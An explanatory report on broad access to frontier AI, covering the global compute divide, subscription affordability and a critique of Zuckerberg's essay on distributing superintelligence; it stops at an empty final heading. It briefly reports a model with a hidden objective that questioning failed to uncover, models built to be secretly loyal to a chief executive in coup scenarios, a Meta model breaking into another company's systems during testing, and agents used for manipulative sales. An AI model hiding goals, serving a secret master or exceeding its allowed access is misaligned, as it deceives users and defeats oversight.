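# Making frontier AI available to everyone: the compute divide, the case for broad access and its risks

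## What access to frontier AI means and who has the computing power

Access to frontier AI is the ability of people, firms and countries to use the most capable AI models and, in a wider sense, to build on them, own them or influence how companies make them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write, program and analyse documents, and increasingly it can work through long tasks by itself, operating other software. A model set up to work this way is called an agent. Only a few companies make frontier models, most of them American and several Chinese. Training and using AI requires compute, which is processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute is expensive and in short supply. The compute divide is the gap between those who have enough of it to build or fully use advanced AI and those who do not.

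Proposals to narrow the compute divide usually aim for broad access, meaning that the general public worldwide can use frontier models for free or at a price most people can afford. Critics object that broad access gives more people the means to cause harm, or that it strengthens whoever supplies the models. Both positions depend on facts about cost and hardware that are easy to get wrong, and on the meaning of "access", a word people use in at least six ways.

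### Training, inference and tokens

A developer trains a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until its predictions improve. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of linked chips. xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). Training produces a file of parameters, also called the model's weights.

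Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for training before the first customer arrives, while inference costs money with every request.

Suppliers measure and bill the use of AI models in tokens. A token is a small unit of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The model takes in the user's request as tokens and writes its answer one token at a time. As a rule of thumb, each new token requires two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 200 trillion operations. Nvidia's H100, the industry's standard chip for comparison, can do at most about 1,000 trillion operations a second at the usual precision, so one chip at full speed would take a fifth of a second. In practice it takes several times as long, because chips seldom get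 near their peak speed when producing text. An AI agent that works on a piece of software for an afternoon may use millions of tokens.

### What "access" can mean

The most common kind of access is a chatbot in a browser or on a phone. Many people now have this without paying, though free versions tend to have usage limits and often use a weaker model than paid versions.

People who can use frontier AI may still be unable to afford enough tokens for heavy use. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) divides differences in access to agents into availability, quality and quantity, and money affects quantity most directly. A person with one agent has a helper, while a company with a thousand can try many approaches to a problem at once, which Sharp and colleagues liken to directing a workforce. The research they review finds that extra agents bring larger gains on harder tasks,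 although returns fall sharply when the agents are too similar.

Someone who wants to make a product needs an API, which lets other software use a model that stays on its developer's computers. With an API, a two-person firm can put a frontier model in its own app without buying chips. But the firm must accept the supplier's prices and rules, has little control over updates, and may be unable to adjust the model's weights to its own data.

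Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it, and no supplier can switch it off afterwards. They still need chips and engineers who can run it. Sharp and colleagues regard neither open weights nor API access as fairer in itself. They say open weights favour people who already have hardware and skill, while an API spares users those requirements but makes them rely on the provider.

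Almost no one, universities included, has the compute to train a frontier model. It is hard to establish how much this matters for science. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) analysed the records of more than five million papers. Papers that combined AI with high-performance computing had a 16% predicted chance of introducing a new term that later authors took up, against roughly 5% for papers that used neither. Countries with more computing capacity also produced more breakthrough papers. But Bianchini and colleagues acknowledge that stronger researchers may get access to the machines first, and scientific supercomputers differ from the clusters that frontier models need.

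Access can also mean having a say in how developers build a model, including which data they use, which languages they work to support and what they forbid. A subscription does not provide this. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that benefits may spread widely while decisions and profits stay with a few firms. Marciniak considers the danger greatest where a service matters to people's lives, has no easy substitute, works opaquely and offers no effective appeal. In weather forecasting, Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, point out that training AI models to reduce average error favours accuracy over rich countries, where observations are densest. A weather office in a poor country can therefore have full use of such a model and still get less accurate forecasts than one in a rich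 country.

### Why each extra user costs money

Every answer from an AI model occupies costly chips for as long as the model is writing. A spreadsheet program runs on the customer's own computer, so supplying one more customer costs the company roughly as much as a download. Ordinary web services run on the company's machines, but fetching a page or a bank balance takes very little computing. AI suppliers process many people's requests together on the same chips, so an extra user at a quiet hour costs little. At a busy hour the chips are full, and the supplier has to get more of them, slow everyone down or turn requests away. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reports that a single AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and that demand still exceeds supply.

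If a billion people each used 10,000 tokens a day, or about ten longish answers, from the 100-billion-parameter model described above, they would need roughly 230,000 H100s. This assumes that demand is spread evenly over the day and that the chips run at a tenth of their peak speed. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), estimates the world's stock of AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so this light use would take between 1 and 2% of it. If each person instead had an agent that used a million tokens a day, they would need 23 million H100s, more than the whole stock. Larger models would raise both numbers and better engineering would lower them, but agents would still need a hundred times as much compute as chatting does. A promise of AI for everyone can mean either level of use, but existing hardware can easily support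 only the lighter one.

### Why old capabilities get cheap and new ones may not

The price of doing a given task with AI tends to fall fast. Developers learn to get the same performance from smaller models, which need fewer operations per token. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to pruning, deduplication and curation. Hardware also improves. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6 times. Inference depends heavily on how quickly chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to one another, so a chip's capacity to run agents can grow faster than its arithmetic speed. Prices also fall when several companies sell the same ability and undercut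 each other.

None of this has had time to happen to a newly released model. Such a model is usually large, few rivals can match it, and its supplier can sell scarce chip time to whoever pays most. Sharp and colleagues observe that more capable models typically have higher prices per token and that complex tasks use more tokens. The two effects multiply. If the price per token falls to a tenth, but a new agent uses thirty times as many tokens on a job as last year's chatbot did, the job costs three times as much, though the result may also be much better.

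People content with a model some way behind the frontier can therefore expect to pay little. An old model is good enough for a letter to a landlord, and Sharp and colleagues accept that a good-enough tier may cover most everyday work. But when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent, the result depends on which agent is better, so cheap access to last year's model may be worth little against an opponent who has this year's.

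### Where the chips stand and who owns them

The best-known map of AI compute is the Oxford Internet Institute's *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024). It lists all the "cloud regions", or clusters of data centres whose computers customers can rent, that six large providers had in October 2023. Three of the providers are American (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three are Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They had regions in 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with GPUs, the type of chip that most AI runs on. The United States and China together had 49 GPU regions, and the other 28 countries had 52.

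The chips varied more in quality than these totals suggest. Nine regions offered the H100, then the newest model, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Thirteen countries had nothing newer than the V100, which dates from 2017. American export rules explain why China lacked the H100, but not why most other countries lacked it too. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach Nvidia's home market first, and that early demand there, combined with economies of scale, keeps later investment in the same places.

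They used this pattern to divide countries into three groups. Compute North countries host chips good enough for developing AI. Compute South countries host chips better suited to running finished models. Compute Desert countries, the great majority, host no public cloud AI compute. Later writers often blur the terms. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), for example, applies "Compute South" to countries that must rent their chips from the North, though "Compute Desert" would fit them better in the original scheme.

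*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a second count by the same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, is the origin of the much-repeated figure of 32 countries with AI data centres. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives that number and adds that more than 150 countries have practically nothing. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives 33, of which 24 have hardware for training and nine have hardware only for inference. Of 132 hubs, 26 are in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. South Africa is the only host in Africa and Brazil the only one in South America. The 2023 list had also included Argentina, Chile and Peru, all with the old V100 chip, so whether a country appears on such a map can depend on which chips and providers the researchers include.

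The 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues counts a region with a handful of GPUs the same as one with tens of thousands. It also leaves out Google's own TPU chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. Cloud companies keep the number of chips in each region secret, but the experts the researchers interviewed generally agreed that American regions were likely to hold more chips of any given type. If so, the real imbalance is worse than the map shows.

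Pilz and colleagues used public information on about 500 AI supercomputers to estimate each country's share of their total performance. They included only machines with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time they started up. In their April 2025 estimate, the United States has about 75% of the total and China about 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to rank high in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles. Because owners choose what to disclose, the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of existing capacity, but Pilz and colleagues believe the country shares are broadly representative. That is plausible for the American lead, which is too large to be a result of patchy reporting, but less certain for China's exact share.

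The newest figures come from customs records and data on domestic chip production. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reported that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The 10% is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 15% for China, which came from adding up known machines rather than following shipments. Smuggling makes China's share even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had entered China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

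Other counts, using different units, also show that capacity is concentrated in a few countries. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), which covers data centres from 2024 through companies' announced plans for 2030, puts 81% of AI-oriented capacity in three countries and 93% in ten. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. That number is a poor measure of AI computing power, since most data centres do other work and one very large site can have more computing power than hundreds of small ones.

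A country can host AI chips without controlling them. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between where compute is located, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms that supplied the chips. The Decoder reports that American companies run 87 hubs worldwide, so at least 61 of them are outside the United States. The host government can tax such a hub and enforce its own rules there, but American law can require the owner to hand over data wherever it is stored. Chinese law can require the same of Chinese owners. Stanford HAI attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to chips designed by the American company Nvidia, and notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip. Almost every country, including the United States, therefore depends on foreign companies for its AI chips.

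Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But companies often rent out the chips they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database counts rented chips under their owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) instead estimates how much compute each developer can use, and ranks both companies among the five largest. Google and Meta also use a good part of their chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A country's share of the chips is therefore only a rough guide to its share of frontier AI.

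Ordinary users mostly don't notice where the chips are. A student in Lagos can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia, and price is more likely than location to keep the student from using the best models. But hosting chips gives a country some power to build and regulate AI, and a country without them is exposed to decisions that others make.

### A $20 subscription in three countries

At the end of 2025, OpenAI charged $20 a month, or $240 a year, for ChatGPT Plus. The essay *Artificial Intelligence for the few* takes this subscription as its test case and compares the price with World Bank figures for gross national income per person. It borrows a rule from the United Nations' work on broadband, which counts a digital service as affordable if it costs at most 2% of that income. By this rule, ChatGPT Plus is affordable where income per person is at least $12,000 a year. The table applies the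 method to three countries, using round incomes close to the World Bank's for 2024, and adds OpenAI's $200-a-month plan for heavy users.

| Country | Income per person, per year | Per month | $20 plan as share of income | $200 plan as share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $84,000 | $7,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| India | $2,700 | $225 | 9% | 89% |
| Nigeria | $1,000 to $1,700 | $83 to $142 | 14 to 24% | 141 to 240% |

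The figure for Nigeria is a range because the naira lost most of its dollar value in 2023 and 2024, so the result depends on the exchange rate used. Even at the low end of that range, the subscription takes nearly fifty times the share of income that it takes in the United States. The averages in the table also overstate what a typical Indian or Nigerian has to spend, because national income includes company profits and government revenue, and a few high earners pull the average up.

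The essay overreaches when it counts anyone who cannot afford a subscription as having no access, which ignores free versions, and when it describes the countries above the 2% line as a handful. The World Bank classes more than eighty economies as high-income, and its threshold of around $14,000 is higher than the $12,000 needed to meet the 2% test. Still, those economies hold only about a sixth of the world's people. For the $200 plan, *Artificial Intelligence for the few* found no country where the average income met the 2% test, and within the United States only the top fifth of earners did. A supplier could charge less in poor countries, but this would be much easier for a chatbot that people use now and then than for heavy use, where every token uses chip time that someone elsewhere would pay more for.

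### The dispute

Supporters of broad access argue that AI is becoming a general means of getting things done, like literacy, and that early advantages compound because people with the best agents learn faster and bargain better. They say people shut out at the start may never catch up, and a few firms and governments will end up making decisions for them. Opponents reply that giving everyone an ability also gives it to the few who would use it to break into hospital computer systems or make a pathogen, and that nobody can recall a model once its weights are out. Some also worry that, even if no user does any harm, if billions of people come to depend on a model they can only rent, the company renting it out will gain more power than any of its customers.

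## Meta's argument for giving everyone superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words, on 10 August 2026. Supporters of broad access usually defend it as fair, and Zuckerberg argues that it is also the safest way to handle superintelligence, his word for AI beyond human ability. He expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that he had put forward the same principles in the Wall Street Journal two weeks earlier.

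Zuckerberg describes a future in which everyone has a personal agent that works around the clock on their health, career, finances and home, along with a tutor and the means to start a business without raising money. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra compute by auction. It would also resume releasing some open-weight models, starting with Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg discusses the usual worries about AI, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. But in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about.

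### The argument in outline

Zuckerberg does not number his premises, but his argument about safety runs roughly like this:

1. People's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, however well its makers designed it.
2. Anyone who alone had a superintelligence would overpower everyone else.
3. People with comparable power check one another, as competitors do in a market and institutions do in a democracy, and the results are better for all of them.
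4. Giving superintelligence to everyone would make their power comparable in this way.
5. The police, the military and others who defend society would still have more compute than criminals, and sometimes better models.

He concludes that the safest policy is to distribute superintelligence widely, and that restricting what individuals can use leads towards centralization and a loss of checks and balances.

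It is hard to dispute that people's values conflict or that a monopoly on superintelligence would be dangerous, but these points only count against a monopoly or a single benevolent machine. Several companies could instead hold the most capable models under outside supervision, or a developer could release a model in stages. To reject these alternatives, Zuckerberg has to rely on the claims that general access makes people's power comparable and that defenders stay ahead of attackers. He supports those claims mainly with three thought experiments, about a lawyer, a business and a cybersecurity expert.

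### The lawyer and the business

Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. Similarly, a single business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but if every business had it, the economy would be more dynamic and more people would share in the gains.

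The lawyer example is strongest for people who now have no lawyer. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, cites a finding that legal representation makes people in US deportation proceedings 35 percentage points less likely to be removed, and a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. A competent AI lawyer would greatly help a tenant who would otherwise face a landlord's attorney alone, and would probably help the landlord less because the landlord already had a competent lawyer.

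Zuckerberg compares a world where one person has a superintelligent lawyer with one where everyone has an equally good one. But under his plan, some people would use a free version while others paid for more compute, so some would have better agents, or more of them. The resulting gap in power is part of what Sharp and colleagues call "agentic inequality".

Anthropic, a rival developer, has tested what happens when everyone has an AI agent but some agents are better. In its *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let agents buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. The agents haggled in four parallel markets, and the employees could not step in. In two markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Opus sold the same item for $2.68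 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

People with the weaker agent mostly failed to notice. On a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so users could not make up for a weak model with tougher instructions. This was a friendly market among volunteers from one office, and only one of the four runs led to real exchanges. A court also has a judge and rules of evidence, which should limit what a better advocate can gain. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that giving everyone an agent makes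 their power comparable.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites this experiment and several others as early evidence that the weaker agent predictably loses. It also argues that agents are still worth having because they could greatly reduce the power online platforms have over their users. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to use agents for hidden fees, false scarcity and other manipulative sales practices, on a scale no human sales team could match. Consumers' own agents could counter this by comparing prices and flagging tricks. A mediocre agent may be able to spot a hidden fee even if it would lose a negotiation against a better agent.

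Cheap agents would help small businesses compete if their main problem today is that they cannot afford a lawyer, a programmer and a marketing department. But Sharp and colleagues describe two ways large firms could pull further ahead. Large firms can use private data to improve their agents, which attracts more users and so brings in more data. They can also run far more agents at once. Frazier reports that Fortune 500 companies already get priority for additional tokens.

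### The auction

Zuckerberg promises that Meta's auction will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. When chips would otherwise stand idle, an auction can bring the price down close to the cost of running them, which helps anyone whose job can wait until night. When demand exceeds supply, the winner has to pay at least what the next bidder offered. The price is then the lowest at which there is enough compute to go round, which may be high.

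The highest bidder is also not always the person who would benefit most. Suppose two people want the last hour of agent time. Ana has $200 to spare this month and wants the agent to appeal against the loss of her disability benefits. She bids $40, or 20% of her spare money. Ben has $20,000 to spare and wants the agent to plan his holiday. He bids $60, or 0.3% of his spare money, and wins.

Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's money adds the same amount of well-being, so that a dollar matters less to someone who has more of them. On that assumption, the most a person is willing to pay can be turned into a measure of benefit:

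benefit = log(money before paying) − log(money after paying)

For Ana this is log(200/160), or about 0.223 with natural logarithms. For Ben it is log(20,000/19,940), or about 0.003. By this measure the hour would do Ana about 74 times as much good as Ben, but the auction gives it to Ben. The ratio depends on the assumption, but any measure in which a dollar is worth more to Ana than to Ben will narrow his lead, and with a wealth gap this large it will usually put Ana ahead.

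The differences between countries are larger still. In Nigeria, Uganda and Pakistan, OpenAI's $200-a-month plan costs more than the average income, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the few*. People there would rarely outbid Americans for the same chips.

An auction is still better than some alternatives. A lottery might give the hour to someone with hardly any use for it, and a queue favours people with time to wait. Among people of similar wealth, bids are a reasonable guide to who needs the compute most. Auction revenue could also help pay for the free version. Economists' standard remedy for Ana's problem is to keep the auction and give her more to bid with.

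Frazier proposes something similar. He uses the word "tokenocracy" for a society in which justice, opportunity and self-government go to those with the largest AI budgets. His example is Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's attorney, her insurer and her largest competitor all use AI against her, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges. Frazier wants Congress to set up a fund that buys tokens in bulk and gives every American a monthly allowance to spend with any certified provider. The fund could be paid for by a levy on large frontier developers or by money the United States already collects to extend broadband. He prefers this to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's idea of giving every citizen a monthly slice of compute on a future OpenAI model, which Frazier says would give a single company too much control.

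With such an allowance, Ana could appeal without outbidding Ben. But if the supply of compute is fixed, every token that goes to Ana leaves less for the auction and raises the price for everyone else. Ben could also still buy more than his allowance, so Ana would remain at a disadvantage if she negotiated with him.

Sharp and colleagues discuss the idea of a guaranteed minimum, which they call "universal basic agency". On this view, agents are what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever else they want from life, and justice requires that everyone can use sufficiently good agents, even if some people have better ones. How good is sufficient is an open question, and the standard may have to rise as other people's agents improve. They also warn that a government that guaranteed access through a single provider could lock people in to that provider and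 weaken competition.

*Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (O'Malley, 2026) describes the same problem at a much higher income. The writer James O'Malley pays for the $20 version of ChatGPT, which regularly shuts him out for hours or days once he has used up his tokens. The next tier would give him five times as many for $100 a month, but he could afford it only by giving up other things. For O'Malley, who is middle-class, this is an annoyance. But he argues that if people's effective intelligence comes to depend on their brains plus whatever compute they can buy, access to compute becomes a matter of social justice, because poor people will be able to do less in nearly every part of life.

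When he writes about jobs, Zuckerberg argues that compute will always be finite, so people will use it for valuable inventions instead of automating existing work. That is possible, but a company that can save a year's wages with a few thousand dollars' worth of tokens will be willing to bid a lot for compute. If compute is scarce enough to protect people's jobs, access to it will also depend on wealth. By the estimate in the previous section, giving just one billion people agents that use a million tokens a day per person would take more chips than the world has.

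### Attackers and defenders

Zuckerberg also argues that one person could break into almost anything with a superintelligent hacking system if nobody else had one. Giving everyone such a system would, in his view, make the world's computers more secure than they are today, because their owners would use it to find and fix weaknesses.

A simple formula shows what this requires:

expected harm = number of malicious users × each one's chance of success × damage per success

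Suppose a company gives a model only to vetted customers, ten of whom are malicious, and then opens it to three billion people. If one in three million of them would use it for a serious attack, the number of malicious users rises a hundredfold, to 1,000. Assuming each successful attack does the same damage as before, total harm falls only if each attacker's chance of success falls more than a hundredfold. The table uses invented figures to show how hard this is to achieve.

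| Access | Malicious users | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 10 | 20% | $50 million | $100 million |
| Everyone, attacks 20 times less likely to succeed | 1,000 | 1% | $50 million | $500 million |
| Everyone, attacks 100 times less likely to succeed | 1,000 | 0.2% | $50 million | $100 million |
| Everyone, attacks 200 times less likely to succeed | 1,000 | 0.1% | $50 million | $50 million |

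In the second row, defenders have done extremely well, but harm is still five times as high as before. Better defence can also reduce the damage, for example if a hospital can restore its records within an hour. So the chance of success multiplied by the damage, rather than the chance alone, has to fall more than a hundredfold.

Zuckerberg could still be right under this formula. Restricting a model may keep it from thousands of defenders as well as most attackers, which would leave attacks with a high chance of success. Criminals who cannot get the newest model will use an older or open-weight one, so any estimate of how many malicious users broad access would add is a guess. The smaller the increase, the less defenders would have to do to offset it.

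Software is the area where defence might improve a hundredfold. One repair can protect every computer that installs it, so a single defender who finds a flaw lowers every attacker's chance of success. A company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it. With enough skill, it can also prove mathematically that a program is free of certain kinds of error, and Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to do this for most of the world's code. But attackers can start using a model the day it is released, while a small clinic may take months to install the repairs, and some old devices will never get them. His argument is therefore more convincing for a future in which the repairs are finished than for the months before that. Because of this delay, some developers let defenders use a model first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026.

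Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, along with engineers who can help. Officials could then find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the model is finished, so the public would not have to wait for it. He prefers this to a fixed review period because he believes American developers could lose their lead over foreign ones with even a month's delay, though he accepts that taking more time may be right when the lead is longer.

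The plan would give defenders a useful head start, but a half-trained model may lack the abilities that make the finished one dangerous. The government could also find a serious problem and have no power to delay the release. Early access for the government is also in tension with Zuckerberg's fear of tyranny. He suggests that the government might have a period of advantage in using advanced systems, which would be a temporary form of the imbalance that the rest of his essay warns against.

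His argument fits biology much less well. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, someone would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people while the disease was spreading. Because a disease spreads by itself, one successful attack would also do enormous damage, so the chance that at least one succeeds matters more than the average outcome. Suppose each malicious user independently has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 1% with ten such users and 63% with 1,000.

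Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. This is a fair reason to expect that few people would try. But such attacks required rare skills during those decades, and part of the worry about AI is that it may supply them. He recommends controlling physical materials, which should be easier than controlling knowledge, and approving new treatments faster. Both would help, and controls on materials could make every attacker less likely to succeed.

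Zuckerberg also writes that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, is right. Waiting for examples works for fraud and most hacking, where early cases are small, but the first engineered pandemic could already be a disaster.

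### Whether mass adoption would show that alignment works

Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers, or people in general, intend. Zuckerberg wants Meta's agents to share the goals of the individual user instead of the company's. He reasons that people will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust. He concludes that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests.

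This conclusion follows only if people can tell whether an agent serves them. In Project Deal they often could not, even though the loss was in dollars and they could see the results. Newton also describes Meta's existing apps as more tolerated than admired, which suggests that billions of people can use a product without believing that it acts in their interest.

Mass use would reveal some faults. If a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, an error that occurs once in a billion tasks would happen about ten times a day, and some users would report it. No laboratory can test on that scale. But users would find such errors only after release, and only if the errors were visible to them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes an experiment with a model that had a hidden objective. Investigators who could see the model's training data found the objective,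 while a team that could only question the model did not. Ordinary users, like the second team, cannot see the training data, however many of them there are.

Five days before the essay appeared, Meta confirmed that one of its models broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like other companies' models in earlier cases, and promised a full account after an investigation. The incident is weak evidence that the model had harmful aims, because human error explains part of it and a model in a hacking test is told to hack something. It is better evidence against inferring that a model is aligned because many people use it, since users asking for recipes or help with a budget would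 never create the situation in which the trouble arose.

Aligning each agent perfectly with its user would not protect other people, since an agent that fully shares a thief's goals would help the thief steal. Zuckerberg accepts that agents need legal and safety boundaries, but he does not explain who should set them or how Meta would enforce them. He also wants a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people do with their agents. Safeguards inside the model could still block dangerous requests, but Meta could not review a suspicious pattern of activity over many conversations. Private mode would also make it much harder for developers to help the police identify people who misuse AI, which Zuckerberg asks them to do.

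### Concentration of power

Davidson and colleagues give the most detailed support for Zuckerberg's fear of monopoly. They point out that even dictators depend on other people. A coup needs soldiers to carry it out, and a government needs officials to obey it, so either can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that outperforms human experts could do this work instead, which could let one person rule with little cooperation from anyone else.

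Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize a country. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only them. A developer's chief executive could build models that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to the chief executive. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as training costs rise, as governments centralise projects for security reasons, and as AI replaces the researchers who now use the strongest models in their work. If everyone had these abilities, they write, a small group would find it hard to seize a country, because others could keep it in check.

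They agree with Zuckerberg up to this point, but they would not share every ability with the public. They would share strategic abilities widely in most cases, cyber abilities first with people who protect critical systems, and military abilities with only a few government bodies that watch one another. Sharing with several independent parties, including auditors and members of rival political parties, can prevent a monopoly without a release to three billion people. It would also add far fewer malicious users, according to the formula above.

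A public release may also do little to reduce exclusive access inside a company, where staff use new models for months before customers do. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months. The public could then have the company's latest public model and still be years behind the people who run the company. Zuckerberg considers the most dangerous scenario to be one in which a developer trains powerful models and keeps them for itself, but he makes no promise in his essay about how soon Meta would release its own.

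Broad distribution also gives power to the distributor. In a reply from Southeast Asia for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt recall that Zuckerberg used similar terms in 2015 to defend subsidised Facebook access for developing countries. They think Facebook was the main beneficiary. United Nations investigators later documented the platform's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Trajano and Luyt argue that a platform that expands quickly and moderates poorly can let harm grow, though they do not claim that subsidised access caused the violence there. They see this as a reason to doubt that AI for everyone would be good in itself.

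They warn that AI could strengthen Meta as subsidised access strengthened Facebook. If people and governments across the region get superintelligence through Meta, each user may be able to do more, while the company gains market power and control over the technology. The benefits will also depend on electricity, skills and how well the models handle local languages, none of which an affordable subscription changes. A reply in Tech Policy Press makes a related criticism of Zuckerberg's political theory, arguing that he may avoid a single centre of control but that billions of agents running on a few companies' infrastructure do not amount to a democracy.

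Zuckerberg proposes some limits on Meta's power. Private mode would keep Meta from reading what people tell their agents, a large change from current policies, which Axios reports let the company train on nearly every interaction. Open-weight models would let people leave Meta's service. He also says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them. But Meta would still decide how the agents behave by default and how much to charge for extra compute. Zuckerberg himself calls Meta a founder-controlled company, and he can outvote the other shareholders in electing the directors who would check him.

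Open weights are the best of these answers, because a user who has downloaded a model does not depend on Meta's goodwill. But in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems that Meta designed, even fully open ones. Lane supports open models and wants many organisations to make them. Zuckerberg also writes that several developers whose models have different values would improve the balance.

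### Losing control without a monopoly

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of their future even if all this succeeds and power over AI is spread among billions of people and many companies. It argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. A government that relies on taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content.

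If AI does most of the work, these incentives weaken. Companies that insist on human approval for each decision lose business to those that don't. Income shifts away from workers, and a state that can tax AI profits has less reason to care what citizens want. Companies that gain from the change use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in its favour. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough.

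Zuckerberg expects competing agents to keep people safe, but in this account competition pushes people out of decisions. A shopkeeper who checks every decision her agent makes will lose customers to a competitor who lets his agent decide. Soon both will let their agents decide, although neither wanted to. Giving everyone an agent could speed this up.

Zuckerberg would reply that new technology has always created new work. He points out that most people were once farmers, and that nobody a generation ago was an app developer. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to harder ones, whereas AI may become better at the harder tasks too. Their argument depends on AI reaching that point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If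 progress stalls while people are still better at many kinds of work, employers and governments will still need them. But Zuckerberg cannot use this objection, because he expects superintelligence within a few years.

Wide ownership might help more than wide access, because people who own shares in AI companies or data centres would still have an income if their labour lost its value. A free AI agent is useful to its user but gives them no claim on the profits.

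### Aguirre's objection

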